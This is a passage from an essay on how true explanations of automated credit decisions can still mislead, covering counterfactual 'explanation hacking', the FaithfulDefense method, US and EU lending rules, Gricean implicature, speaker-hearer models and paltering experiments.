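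Sullivan and Kasirzadeh call a motivated search through the counterfactuals "explanation hacking", after p-hacking in the social sciences. Researchers conventionally treat a result as significant if data at least as striking would turn up less than 5% of the time when there is no real effect. A researcher who runs 20 independent tests of effects that don't exist has a 64% chance of at least one significant result (1 − 0.95²⁰). Someone who keeps switching variables, or collecting data until the result is significant, can therefore nearly always find something to publish. Similarly, a company with thousands of counterfactuals can look for the ones that hide a bias, or give the applicant one explanation and the regulator another.

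The analogy fits the search well but the result less well. A p-hacked finding is often false, and other researchers can expose it by repeating the study, whereas a hacked counterfactual is true. If an auditor reran the bank's model with $50,000 less debt and $20,000 more income, it would approve the loan every time. The auditor would have to look at the explanations the bank passed over to find the fault.

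Sullivan and Kasirzadeh would put understanding first. Every decision should come with an explanation that aims at its core reasons, and if the bank also has useful advice, it should give that separately and call it a recommendation. They compare this to teaching someone the rules of a game instead of telling them the next move. They also borrow a remedy for p-hacking, which is that developers should register the assumptions and values behind their method in advance, then stick to the method even when it produces an explanation that somebody dislikes. They would drop interfaces that let people flip through candidate explanations until one suits them, at least as a way of explaining decisions.

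Registration would stop a bank from choosing a convenient explanation case by case, but the bank could still register a convenient method, such as "report only feasible changes". An auditor could at least read that rule and object to it. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh accept that their approach reduces the risk of hacking without removing it, and they don't offer a procedure for finding the core reasons. They suggest looking for factors that stay influential across many applicants, or for the counterfactual nearest to the applicant's actual situation.

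### In defence of advice

Many researchers would rather give the borrower the debt explanation. They use the term recourse for advice that tells a person what to change to get a better decision from the system. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh quote its best-known philosophical defence, by Suresh Venkatasubramanian and Mark Alfano (2020), who argue that people with recourse have the power to reverse decisions "across a range of counterfactual scenarios", rather than only a single decision. People live by long plans made up of smaller ones, and they need to know in advance which steps will work. A person who wants to buy a house at 67 can work towards a target for debt and income, but can't act on advice to be younger.

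Sullivan and Kasirzadeh reply that it helps to know which options are closed. If the borrower knows that age weighed heavily, they can compare years of paying down debt with trying a different lender. They also object to the word. In ordinary English, having recourse includes being able to dispute a decision, so the technical sense borrows some moral credit that it hasn't earned. And advice tends to shift responsibility, because it treats the applicant's finances as the thing that needs fixing and takes for granted that the bank's system is fair. (Advice can also simply fail when someone follows it.)

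Sullivan and Kasirzadeh don't want banks to stop giving advice, and defending recourse doesn't require a bank to keep quiet about age, so one letter could give both explanations. Helping applicants plan can justify including the debt explanation, but it doesn't justify leaving out age.

### Whether there is a main cause

The understanding-first proposal works only if there are core reasons to find. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh stipulate that age weighed most in the borrower's case. They consider the objection that every true counterfactual gives a true reason, so none can be "the" reason. They answer that some reasons matter more than others, which can be judged by how direct a cause is, whether it came first, or how much it explains. But these standards can favor different causes. In Lewis's crash, the brake was a more direct cause than the drinking, while the driver's upbringing came before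 both.

Removing the ice, the tire, the drinking, the corner or the other car would have prevented the whole crash. If each cause's share were the portion of the crash that its removal would have prevented, each share would be 100%, and the five would add up to 500%.

Even when points simply add up, as in the loan model, the ranking of causes depends on the units. Suppose one program measures distance in steps of five years of age or $10,000 of debt or income. Being seven years younger is then 1.4 steps away and the change in debt and income is 7 steps away, so age gives the nearest counterfactual. If another program uses steps of one year or $50,000, the distances swap, and debt and income give the nearest counterfactual. The model makes the same decisions either way. Barocas and colleagues point out that, in practice, a year in the same job might be equivalent to $5,000 of annual income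 in one lender's data and $10,000 in a competitor's. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh acknowledge in a footnote that there may be no single objective measure of closeness, and set the problem aside.

This is a serious problem for any method meant to find the main reason, but it is a much weaker defense of the bank. The debt explanation misleads because it leaves the applicant thinking that age played no part, which is false whether age ranked first or third. An explanation can therefore mislead even when no cause is the main one. It only has to omit a cause that the hearer didn't know about and that would have changed what they believed or did if they had known.

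That standard applies Lewis's idea of relevance to the hearer's inquiry instead of the speaker's. It creates a problem that Barocas and colleagues call the autonomy paradox. To know which facts would matter to an applicant, a lender would need to know about the applicant's health, family and plans, and collecting all that would invade the applicant's privacy. People do give such details to lawyers and let them decide what is worth mentioning, but lawyers have a duty to act in their clients' interests, while lenders have no such duty to the people they turn down.

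### Rules that are never false

One response to hacking is to use models that people can read instead of explaining opaque ones after the fact. Babic and Cohen (2023) recommend this in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, even though it can reduce accuracy. They complain that after-the-fact explanations are not unique and often fail to give the actual reasons for a decision. With a readable model, it would be possible to tell whether an explanation was faithful, but the lender would still choose how much of the model to show.

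In *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent*, Zhong, Chen and Rudin (2025) present FaithfulDefense, a method for giving explanations that are always faithful but reveal as little as possible about a lender's model. A rival can copy a secret model by sending it made-up applications and training another model on the answers. Explanations speed this up, because a rule such as "we refuse everyone with an income under 5,000" reveals the outcome for a whole class of applicants at once. The researchers worry that if lenders can't protect readable models, they may go back to opaque ones with unfaithful explanations.

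The method works on models made of rules. Each rule is a set of conditions, and the model refuses anyone who meets every condition of at least one rule. If r is the set of conditions in a rule that the applicant met, and e is the set of conditions in the explanation, the explanation counts as faithful when

r ⊆ e

The explanation must contain the whole rule, but it may also contain other conditions that the applicant happens to meet. Suppose the rule is "income under 5,000" and the applicant is 19. The explanation "income under 5,000 and age 20 or under" is faithful, since the model refuses everyone who fits that description. The software picks the extra conditions so that as few people as possible in the lender's data fit the full explanation. If 200 people in the data have incomes under 5,000 and only 12 of those are 20 or under, adding the age condition means a rival learns the model's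 decision for 12 people instead of 200.

The team tested this on three credit datasets, with 10,459, 1,000 and 480 records, against simulated attackers who could each send 2,000 applications. To check faithfulness, they used the explanations to predict refusals and counted how often these predictions flagged someone the model had not refused. FaithfulDefense had a false positive rate of zero on all three datasets. LIME, a widely used method that fits a simple surrogate model around a single decision, had rates of 19.78%, 15.71% and 3.33%. On the two larger datasets, attackers who received FaithfulDefense explanations usually built worse copies of the model than those who received the plain rules, but the advantage was less clear on the smallest. In some tests the attackers did about as badly as if they had received no explanations.

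That is a success against rivals, but a refused applicant, much like a rival, wants to know how the model would treat a different case. The 19-year-old will probably think that turning 21 would help. It wouldn't, because the rule depends only on income. The explanation accurately describes whom the model refuses, but if read as a list of causes, it includes age, which had no effect on the decision.

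Zhong and colleagues defend the extra condition by noting that the lender could have split its rule in two, one for people aged 20 or under and one for everyone older, without changing any decision. The explanation with the age condition would then be a complete rule of the new model. That is true, but the new model would also refuse a 21-year-old with the same income, so age still wouldn't affect anyone's result.

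An applicant may also meet two rules at once, for instance by having a low income and no job. Let I and U be 1 when the applicant meets the income rule and the unemployment rule, and let R be 1 when the model refuses. Then R = max(I, U), as in the forest fire with two possible sources. FaithfulDefense names one rule and adds a notice that there may be other reasons. The notice is a sensible precaution, but an applicant told only about income could double their income and be refused again for having no job.

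Zhong and colleagues say they don't aim to provide recourse, because telling people what to change would reveal which factors the model uses. They still hope applicants will use the explanations to check their data, appeal or improve their situation. Checking data seems realistic, since an applicant can see that the lender has the wrong income on file. Improving one's situation is harder when some of the conditions are padding. Their experiments measured what attackers could learn and involved no applicants, so nobody knows how many people the padding would mislead.

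### People and the systems they are in

The explanations so far all cite facts about the applicant, but some refusals also have causes that no such fact would reveal. In *Forms of Explanation* (1981), the philosopher Alan Garfinkel describes a teacher who decides beforehand that exactly one student will get an A. Mary gets it because she wrote an original paper. This explanation is true, and it is individual because it cites something about her. Any classmate could have taken the A from her by writing a better paper, but only the grading policy explains why there would not have been two As however well they all wrote. An explanation that cites the policy is structural because it concerns the arrangement in which people compete or choose, rather than what any one of them did.

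Sally Haslanger applied the idea to social injustice, and Sullivan and Kasirzadeh cite her for the claim that some injustices show up only in explanations at the level of society. Their example is COMPAS, a tool that scores arrested people on their risk of being arrested again. A defendant might be told, accurately, that the score was high because of three earlier arrests. But if the police patrol that defendant's neighbourhood far more heavily than others, the patrols are part of the reason for the arrests, and the individual explanation makes the defendant seem solely responsible.

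Structural explanations have drawbacks too. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh admit that software would need a great deal of background knowledge about society to produce them. A defendant also needs the individual explanation, because one of the three arrests might belong to someone else with the same name. Structural explanations can also shift blame, just as individual ones can. A bank that attributes its refusals to "historic inequality in the credit market" may be telling the truth but leaving out its own decision to count age. The retirement explanation is about one applicant, but it reveals that policy.

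### What the law asks for besides truth

American law limits a lender's choice of which reasons to give. Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, a lender must disclose all the principal reasons for a refusal, even if the applicant can't see what a factor, such as the age of a car, has to do with creditworthiness. The bank that mentions only debt and income would break this rule if the applicant's age was a principal reason. Naming age would give the applicant a reason to ask whether the bank had discriminated illegally. It would not prove that the bank had, because the law prohibits age discrimination in lending but permits lenders to consider age in certain scoring systems.

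Neither the statutes nor the regulation clearly defines a principal reason, as Barocas and colleagues point out. The CFPB's commentary suggests two ways to find one, and accepts any method that gives similar results to either. A lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. The two can disagree. Take the 65-year-old's 2, 5 and 4 points for age, debt and income, and invent some averages:

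| | Age | Debt | Income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Average of those who just passed | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| Shortfall | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Average of all applicants | 5 | 9 | 7 |
| Shortfall | 3 | 4 | 3 |

The first method ranks age highest, while the second ranks debt highest. A lender could list all three factors here, but real models may use dozens. According to the commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help, so the choice of method can determine whether age is listed at all.

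Barocas and colleagues think principal reasons have one advantage over counterfactuals. Both methods of choosing the reasons compare the applicant with an average instead of looking for the easiest way to pass, so they are more likely to expose a factor that nobody can change. But the reasons can be very vague. A lender may write "length of residence" without saying whether the applicant's was too short. Barocas and colleagues also say it isn't clear that lenders use either method.

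When FaithfulDefense pads an explanation with a factor that the model ignores, it seems to conflict with the requirement to name only factors that the system actually scored. Zhong and colleagues nevertheless present complete faithfulness as a way to satisfy the law.

The duty is still in force, but the regulator has withdrawn much of its guidance on how it applies to AI. A CFPB circular (2023) told lenders with complex models not to pick reasons from a sample checklist if those reasons didn't accurately reflect the principal ones. Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025) lists that circular. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists an earlier circular on complex algorithms as withdrawn on 12 May 2025.

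A larger change took effect on 21 July 2026. The National Consumer Law Center, an American advocacy group, explains in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* that the new rule leaves the notices unchanged but removes the "effects test", under which a neutral-looking practice could count as discrimination because of its results. Regulation B now requires proof of intentional discrimination, so applicants who learn that length of residence counted against them can make less use of that information under the regulation. When the group wrote, plaintiffs were asking a federal court to strike down the rule.

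In the European case, which concerned a phone contract worth €10 a month, the court required a different kind of explanation. The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) says that the company must enable the customer to understand which of their personal data it used and how. A bank that used age could hardly comply without mentioning it, even if age was not a principal reason. The court added that it "could in particular be appropriate" to say how much different data would have changed the result. A legal commentary, *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), treats this information as part of the requirement, but the court's own summary does not.

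Handing over the algorithm would not be enough, because the explanation has to be concise and intelligible. The court wanted customers to be able to challenge decisions, and a formula that contains every factor may not help them do that. The judgment also binds national courts in other EU countries when they face a similar issue. If a company objects that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to a regulator or a court, which decides how much the customer may see.

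## What hearers infer from the cause that is named

Most rules on loan refusals concern what a lender must state, but applicants also draw conclusions from what the lender chose to state. Someone whose letter lists only debt and income will assume the lender would have mentioned anything else that mattered.

### Saying and implying

The philosopher Paul Grice called what a speaker conveys without saying it "implicature". He argued in 1975 that people in a conversation expect one another to be helpful by telling the truth, giving enough information, keeping to the point and being clear. When a remark seems to fall short, listeners look for a reason. In one of Grice's examples, a teacher writes a reference for a former pupil who has applied for a philosophy job. The teacher writes only that the pupil's English is excellent and that he came to tutorials regularly. The teacher must know more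 than that, so the reader concludes that the pupil is no good at philosophy.

Speakers can take back an implicature without contradicting themselves. The teacher could have added that the pupil was also a gifted philosopher. "The car crashed because the road was icy" suggests that the driver was sober, but the speaker could add that the driver was also drunk. The suggestion isn't part of the first sentence's literal meaning, so that sentence stays true even when the suggestion is false.

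The usual distinction between lying and misleading rests on this difference. In *Lying, Misleading, and Negligent Falsehood*, the philosopher Jennifer Saul (2021) defines a lie roughly as a statement the speaker knows is false and makes in order to deceive. A deliberately misleading statement is true, but the speaker uses it to give the audience a false belief. Saul's invented example of a lie is "I'm an expert on statistics", and her misleading alternative is that she has appeared on a United Nations statistical panel. A real case is President Bill Clinton's statement in 1998 that "there is no improper relationship" between him and Monica Lewinsky. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Lying, Misleading, and What is Said* explains that this may not have been a lie, because it was true if "is" refers only to the present and the relationship was already over.

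### What one cause suggests about the others

Suzy has applied to medical school, which requires her to pass tests in anatomy and physiology. Her flatmate remembers that she knew one subject well and the other badly, but not which. Suzy then says, "I got into med school because I passed anatomy!" Most people would guess that anatomy was her weak subject. Kirfel, Icard and Gerstenberg, in *Inference From Explanation*, use this case to introduce two experiments on how much hearers learn from a sentence of the form "E because C". They propose that hearers consider what they themselves would have said in each possible situation, and so infer that Suzy would have mentioned physiology if passing that test had been the surprise.

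The guess depends on a habit that earlier research had found in speakers. When an outcome requires both causes, min(A, B) in the earlier equations, people usually name the abnormal one, meaning the one that was unlikely or broke a rule. When either cause would have been enough, max(A, B), they tend to name the normal one.

For the first experiment, Kirfel and colleagues recruited 210 people online and kept the 154 who passed their checks. Some watched animations in which two billiard balls, A and B, rolled towards barriers. One barrier let a ball through 80% of the time and the other 20%. In one version, both balls had to get through to knock a third ball, E, through a gate, and in the other, one was enough. The other participants saw an office with a motion detector. The boss had told one employee to come in at nine and the other to stay away, but both came in and the detector went off.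 Depending on the version, it took either one person or two to set it off.

Participants first chose between two explanations of what they had seen. When both causes were necessary, 89% named the abnormal one, such as the employee who should have stayed away. When either was sufficient, only 32% did. Next they saw a similar scene but couldn't tell which cause was abnormal. They learned that someone had explained it by naming, say, ball A, and judged whether ball A was normal or abnormal. On a scale from 0 for certainly normal to 100 for certainly abnormal, their average answer was 85 when both causes were necessary and 41 when either was sufficient. Since 41 is close to undecided, participants strongly inferred that the named cause was abnormal only when both causes were necessary.

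In the office version, 91% of the participants who knew that the detector needed two people leaned towards thinking that the employee Ben named was the one who had disobeyed. Ben had said only that the detector went off because, for example, Billy entered the office. Hearers may therefore infer that a person did something wrong when a speaker names that person's action as the cause. The apartment fire also needed two causes, so if the tenants reason like these participants, they will tend to infer from the landlord's answer that their bookshelves were the irregular part.

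The second experiment reversed the problem. The 143 participants who remained, out of 213, knew which cause was normal but not how the causes combined. They put the chance that both causes had been necessary at 74 on a 100-point scale when Ben named the abnormal cause, and at 27 when he named the normal one. So a flatmate who knew that anatomy was Suzy's weak subject, but didn't know the admission rules, would conclude that she had needed both passes. A tenant who knows that bookshelves are ordinary may draw the opposite conclusion about the fire, that the bookshelves alone were enough to spread it.

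Kirfel and colleagues show that the first of these ratings is close to what Bayes' rule predicts. In this experiment, 87% of participants named the abnormal cause when both were necessary and 33% did so when either was sufficient. If the two arrangements are equally likely beforehand, then

P(both necessary | abnormal cause named) = (0.87 × 0.5) / (0.87 × 0.5 + 0.33 × 0.5) = 0.725

For the normal cause, the correct percentages are 13% and 67%, which give a prediction of 0.13 / (0.13 + 0.67), or about 0.16. The paper instead gives 0.275, which matches the observed 27 almost exactly but is just 1 minus 0.725. Compared with 0.16, the participants' answers moved in the right direction but were more cautious than the rule implies.

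Hearers in both experiments had a good deal of help, because they had only two causes and two possible scenes to consider. The researchers also removed more than a quarter of the people they had recruited, many of whom may have been confused. Hearers outside a laboratory rarely know so much about the speaker's options, so they may infer less, or infer just as much with less justification.

### Speakers who break the pattern

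The calculation also shows how a true explanation can mislead. Let p be how often a speaker names the abnormal cause when both are necessary, and q how often the speaker does so when either is sufficient. If the two arrangements are equally likely, a hearer who learns that the abnormal cause was at work should believe that both were necessary with probability

p / (p + q)

The hearer needs the values of p and q for this particular speaker, but usually has only a sense of how people generally talk, and many speakers talk differently. In the second experiment, 80 of the 143 participants followed the pattern, 44 named the abnormal cause in both arrangements, 16 named the normal cause in both, and 3 reversed the pattern.

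Suppose Suzy always names the abnormal cause, and her medical school accepts anyone who passes either test. She passes both and tells a friend that she got in because she passed anatomy. This is true on Halpern and Pearl's repaired test, since her place depends on anatomy once we set physiology to a fail. For Suzy, p and q are both 1, so her friend can't learn anything about the rules from which test she names, and the right probability is still 0.5. If the friend assumes the usual pattern, she will arrive at 0.725 instead. If she is also bad at anatomy but good at physiology, she may decide not to apply to a school that would have taken her.

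The participants seem to have relied partly on their own habits. Those who followed the pattern themselves shifted their answers by 59 points on the scale between hearing the abnormal cause and hearing the normal one, while those who always named the abnormal cause shifted theirs by only 31. The second group was right to be less confident, but if everyone had talked as they did, their answers should not have shifted at all.

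The pattern may exist because it directs people to the cause that makes the most difference. Kirfel and colleagues work this out for the billiard balls, and the same numbers apply to Suzy. Suppose she has a 20% chance of passing anatomy and an 80% chance of passing physiology. If she needs both, her chance of admission is 80% once she has passed anatomy and zero if she has failed it. That is a difference of 80 points, compared with 20 for physiology. If one pass is enough, the figures swap and physiology matters more, because failing anatomy would still leave her an 80% chance.

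Other researchers think that people name abnormal causes to assign blame, which seems plausible for the employees but odd for billiard balls. Kirfel and colleagues also point out that naming normal causes would convey just as much if everyone did it. Hearers need speakers to follow a pattern that the hearers know. Software that explains AI decisions may follow a rule that its users have never seen, such as listing the largest scores first.

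### A model of speaker and hearer

Harding and colleagues turn this kind of reasoning into a general model of explanation, using what linguists call the rational speech acts framework. The framework starts with an imaginary hearer who takes words literally. It then adds a speaker who chooses words with that hearer in mind, and a more realistic hearer who considers why the speaker chose them.

The literal hearer starts with a probability for each possible situation w. On hearing a statement m, he rules out the situations in which m is false and scales up the rest in proportion:

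P₀(w | m) ∝ P(w) if m is true in w, and 0 otherwise

Here "E because C" is true whenever C is one of the causes of E. The hearer also has a decision to make, and each action a brings some reward in each situation. He chooses an action with probability proportional to

exp(β_L × expected reward of a)

where β_L measures how rational he is. At zero he picks at random, and as it grows he becomes more and more certain to pick the best action.

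The speaker knows the true situation. For each statement she could make, she works out the average reward U(m, w) that the literal hearer would earn after hearing it. She then chooses m with probability proportional to

exp(β_S × (U(m, w) − cost of m))

where β_S is her own rationality. The cost covers the effort of saying and following a long or obscure statement.

The last figure, the pragmatic hearer, reasons about this speaker. He weights each situation by how likely she would have been to say m in it:

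P(w | m) ∝ P(w) × P(speaker says m | w)

The goodness of an explanation is the reward its hearer can expect in the actual situation after hearing it, minus the reward he could have expected without it. Harding and colleagues note that goodness can be negative, in which case the speaker would have done better to give no explanation.

One of their examples shows how a pragmatic hearer can learn from an omission. Bob arrives late to meet Alice and Charlie, and Charlie is cross. Bob knows that his lateness is one cause, but wonders if Charlie is also upset about a birthday that Bob forgot last week. When Charlie leaves the room, Bob asks Alice, who says, "Because you were late." If Bob took this literally, he would learn nothing new. As a pragmatic hearer, he reasons that Alice would have mentioned the birthday if it had mattered, so he apologises for being late and doesn't bring the birthday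 up with Charlie. Alice's answer is the most helpful one she could have given, but it would not count as an explanation under Halpern and Pearl's definition, which requires a cause that the hearer didn't already know about.

Alice's answer is helpful only because she knows what Charlie is thinking. If she has never heard about the birthday, she will give the same answer just as sincerely, and Bob may fail to make an apology he owes.

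### The thatched roof

The model can also put a number on the harm that a true explanation does. In another of Harding and colleagues' examples, a thatched house burns down during a drought. Bob knows both facts about the house but has no idea which of them causes fires. He considers four possibilities equally likely. Thatch alone was the cause, or drought alone was, or both were necessary, or either was sufficient. His own roof is thatched, and he is deciding whether to replace it. The rewards are

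| | Thatch alone | Drought alone | Both necessary | Either sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the roof | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep the roof | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |

The thatched roof and the drought were both necessary for the fire, so Alice can truthfully say "because the roof was thatched" or "because of the drought". Each statement rules out one possibility in four, so they are equally informative about what caused the fire. Harding and colleagues use the case to show that they are not equally useful. Bob's decision depends only on whether thatch was a cause, so a helpful speaker would mention the thatch.

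They don't calculate what happens if Alice mentions only the drought, so the following calculation is not from their paper, though it uses their equations and rewards. It assumes that speakers choose only between these two statements, say only what is true and face no penalty for either. The rationality parameter is 1 for the listener and 10 for the speaker.

With no explanation, keeping the roof has an expected reward of (−1 + 1 − 1 − 1) / 4 = −0.5. Replacing it has a reward of 0, so Bob replaces it if he maximizes expected reward.

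A literal hearer who is told about the drought rules out thatch alone and gives each remaining possibility a probability of 1/3. Keeping the roof then has an expected reward of −1/3, so with a rationality of 1 he keeps it with probability e^(−1/3) / (1 + e^(−1/3)) ≈ 0.417. If he is told about the thatch instead, the expected reward is −1 and the probability falls to 0.269.

Now take the speaker's side. If both causes were necessary, or either was sufficient, a hearer who keeps the roof loses 1. The drought statement is therefore worth −0.417 to the speaker and the thatch statement −0.269, and she chooses the drought with probability

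1 / (1 + e^(10 × (0.417 − 0.269))) ≈ 0.185

The probability that she names drought is 1 if drought alone was the cause, because it is the only cause she can truthfully name, and 0 if thatch alone was the cause.

The pragmatic Bob puts these together. After hearing "because of the drought", he believes that drought alone was the cause with probability

1 / (1 + 0.185 + 0.185) ≈ 0.73

up from 0.25 before Alice spoke. Keeping the roof now has an expected reward of 0.73 − 0.27 = 0.46, so he keeps it. Because thatch really does cause fires, his actual reward is −1, whereas without the explanation he would have replaced the roof and received 0. The goodness of Alice's true explanation is −1.

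If Bob had taken her literally, he would have been safe, because he would still have expected to lose by keeping the roof. He keeps it because he thinks a helpful speaker would have mentioned thatch if it had mattered.

The result doesn't depend much on the chosen numbers. For any positive speaker rationality and any positive, finite listener rationality, a speaker who knows that thatch was a cause will mention the drought less than half the time, so the probability of drought alone stays above one half and Bob keeps the roof. Removing the restriction to true statements lowers that probability to about 0.60, and Bob still keeps the roof. If Bob chooses with a rationality of only 1, the explanation raises his chance of keeping the roof from 0.38 to 0.61, so its goodness is about −0.24.

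The exception is a perfectly rational literal hearer, which Harding and colleagues assume in most of their examples. He would replace the roof whichever statement he heard, so the speaker has no reason to prefer one to the other. The probability of drought alone is then exactly 0.5, and keeping and replacing the roof are tied.

A misleading omission can also come from a wish to be brief. In another example from the paper, Bob's milk has disappeared, and he knows that Charlie, Dana or both took it. Alice knows that both did but finds it easier to say "Charlie took it." Bob's reward in the example is highest when he confronts exactly the people responsible. If he considers the three possibilities equally likely, without an explanation he will confront both roommates, which is the best response. After Alice's answer, he assumes that she would have named Dana too if Dana had taken some, so he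 confronts only Charlie.

### Adding "among other causes"

Alice could say that the house burned down because of the drought, among other causes. In the four-possibility model, this explanation doesn't mislead Bob at all. The only other candidate is thatch, so he can be sure that thatch was a cause, and he replaces his roof.

The phrase works less well when there are more candidate causes. Suppose Bob thinks exactly one other thing contributed to the fire, equally likely to be the thatch, the old wiring or a neighbour's bonfire. The probability that thatch was a cause is now 1/3, so keeping the roof has an expected reward of 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3, and he keeps it. The phrase also adds very little in ordinary conversation, where everyone knows events have many causes. FaithfulDefense's notice that there may be other reasons has the same weakness.

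Alice has better options. If she looked only into the weather, she can say so. Bob then has no reason to infer anything from her silence about the roof, and his beliefs return to those of the literal hearer, which would lead him to replace the roof. If she knows about the thatch, she can mention it instead of the drought. Naming both causes would be no more useful for Bob's decision than naming the thatch alone. But to choose the right cause, she has to know what he is deciding, and he may not have told her.

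### Who is at fault

Bob's inference was reasonable, although he reached the false conclusion himself and a defender of Alice could say that he should have asked about the roof. According to Kirfel and colleagues, a hearer assumes that the speaker is cooperative, uses "because" in the normal way and knows the relevant facts. Bob also assumed that Alice knew what he had to decide. People could hardly talk to one another if they had to check all these assumptions every time.

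How much blame Alice deserves depends on which assumption failed. If she didn't know that Bob's roof was thatched, she did little wrong, and he could have prevented the mistake by telling her. If she knew about his roof but hadn't checked whether thatch was a cause, she was careless not to tell him that she hadn't checked. If she knew everything and sells thatch for a living, she deceived him.

Philosophers disagree about whether that last case is any better than a lie. *Lying, Misleading, and Dishonesty* contrasts Saul, who argues that the distinction between lying and misleading has no moral significance, with Seana Shiffrin, who argues that lying is distinctively wrong. Shiffrin's position doesn't help Alice much, because misleading someone can be wrong even if lying is wrong in some further way. It would also be strange for Alice to excuse herself because Bob drew the conclusion, when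 she chose her words so that he would.

### Paltering

In *Artful Paltering*, Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2016) studied what they call paltering, the use of true statements to create false impressions. They distinguish it from lying and from silently letting someone's mistake stand. Their experiments involved negotiations, where one side asks about a plan or product but seldom asks why something happened. The results therefore bear on explanations only indirectly, through the inferences hearers draw from a true answer.

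The clearest evidence comes from a face-to-face experiment in which 80 students each played a landowner. The land was worth more than $60 million to a commercial developer but at most $44 million to someone building ordinary housing. Students earned more real money if they negotiated a higher price. Each negotiated with a trained assistant playing a buyer who secretly planned a commercial development. When a student asked about commercial plans, some buyers told the truth and some lied. The rest gave a true but misleading answer that began, "We have only ever developed residential property before."

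| Buyer's answer | Sellers who believed the plan was commercial | Average lowest price they would accept | Honesty rating after learning the truth (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 92% | $53.6 million | 6.0 |
| True but misleading | 8% | $46.5 million | 3.0 |
| False | 3% | $45.2 million | 2.3 |

The misleading truth did almost as much damage as the lie, and none of the differences between those two groups was statistically significant. The sellers had good reason to be suspicious, since they knew the buyer would gain from a low price. Grice's account starts from the idea that hearers expect speakers to try to help, but hearers evidently still draw the inference when they know that the speaker's interests conflict with theirs. Tenants and loan applicants are in much the same position as these sellers.

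People also find paltering more acceptable than lying. In another experiment, 550 people imagined selling a used car that had twice failed to start. A buyer asked whether the car had ever had problems. Half the participants chose between admitting the truth and lying. The other half chose between admitting the truth and paltering by saying that the car drove smoothly and had started in freezing weather the week before. Admitting the truth gave them a 30% chance of a $1 bonus, lying an 80% chance, and paltering only a 60% chance. Even so, 71% of those who could palter did so, compared with 55% of those who could lie. On a seven-point scale of how ethical the option was, participants rated the palter at 4.1 and the lie at 2.1.

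People who are misled this way judge it more harshly than those who mislead them. Rogers and colleagues had 98 pairs negotiate over the land in an online chat, and told some of the buyers to palter. Those buyers rated their own honesty at 5.0 out of 7, while the sellers, once they knew the truth, rated it at 2.8. Palterers who reached a deal made about $1.6 million more in the game than buyers told to be honest, but 15% of their negotiations ended without a deal, compared with 2% for the honest buyers. If failed negotiations count as zero profit, the two groups did equally well.

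It is less certain how common paltering is outside the laboratory. In a survey of 184 executives on a negotiation course, 52% said that they paltered in at least some of their negotiations. One of the paper's five authors, Francesca Gino, has since been accused of falsifying data in other research, which Gino denies. The other four record who collected the paper's data on a Many Co-Authors page, *Living #49*. Three of them say that Gino was involved in collecting data for the survey but not for the other studies, and the fourth doesn't know. This is a reason to treat the survey separately. Rogers has posted the survey data so that others can check it.

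In their last experiment, Rogers and colleagues compared palters that answered a direct question with palters the speaker volunteered. Participants judged the answers less ethical, partly because a question seemed to create an obligation to reply properly. A landlord who tells his tenants why their building burned, or a bank that tells an applicant why it refused a loan, is usually answering a question too.

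## Contrast, wording and level of detail

The wording of a why-question often leaves open what would count as a good answer. In *The Scientific Image*, Bas van Fraassen (1980) finds three questions in "Why did Adam eat the apple?" Someone might want to know why Adam ate it rather than someone else, why he ate the apple rather than another fruit, or why he ate it rather than handing it back to Eve. "Because he was hungry" answers the third question well but the second poorly, since a hungry man could just as well have eaten a pear.

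A question's contrast is the alternative the questioner has in mind. People rarely state it, because it is usually obvious to everyone in the conversation. When it isn't, a true answer to one question can pass for an answer to another.

### Why this rather than that

In a well-known story, a priest asks the American bank robber Willie Sutton why he robs banks, and Sutton replies that banks are where the money is. The priest wanted to know why Sutton robbed banks instead of living honestly, but Sutton explained why he robbed banks instead of other places, such as bakeries.

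In *Making a Difference*, Lipton says that a good answer to "Why P rather than Q?" must cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the case of Q. Lewis had earlier required only a cause of P that would not have been a cause of Q if Q had happened. In his example, he went to Monash University in 1979 rather than to Oxford because Monash invited him, and that invitation would not have been a cause of his going to Oxford. If Oxford had invited him too, the Monash invitation would still pass Lewis's test, but it would no longer explain why he chose Monash. On Lipton's account, it explains the choice only if Oxford did not invite him.

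The account also explains a medical case that van Fraassen discusses. A mother asks why her eldest son has paresis, a brain disease that syphilis can cause after many years. "Because he had untreated syphilis" is a good answer if she is comparing him with his brothers. If she knows that every other member of his country club also had untreated syphilis, and she is asking why only he fell ill, the same answer is useless, even though syphilis is still the cause.

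A borrower can make the same mistake without noticing. Take the 65-year-old applicant and the invented scoring model from earlier, in which the bank approves anyone with at least 18 points. Suppose the bank lent to this applicant ten years ago, when their debt and income were the same as now, and has just lent to a colleague of the same age and income who owes $70,000 less.

| | Age | Debt | Income | Total |
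|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant now | 2 | 5 | 4 | 11 |
| Applicant ten years ago | 12 | 5 | 4 | 21 |
| Colleague | 2 | 12 | 4 | 18 |

The applicant, thinking of the earlier loan, asks why the bank refused this time. The bank answers, "Because of your debt." That is true, since the bank would have approved the loan if the applicant had owed $70,000 less. It is also a good explanation of why the colleague got a loan and the applicant didn't. But it can't explain why the bank said yes ten years ago and no today, because the debt was the same both times and only the applicant's age had changed. An applicant who takes the answer as a reply to their own question will probably conclude, wrongly, that the bank has become stricter about debt or has the wrong figure on file.

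The bank could have prevented this by stating its contrast, as in "Your debt is higher than that of people your age whom we approved." The applicant could then at least see that the bank had compared them with people of the same age, and could ask what happens when it compares people of different ages.

Lipton thinks that people who ask about somebody else are often asking about themselves. The applicant wants to know what would have had to be different for the bank to approve the loan, but that question is too vague to have one answer, as the 36 ways of finding seven points showed. Naming the colleague narrows it. But whoever picks the comparison also picks which differences can appear in the answer. For example, a bank that compares refused 65-year-olds only with approved 65-year-olds will never have to mention age.

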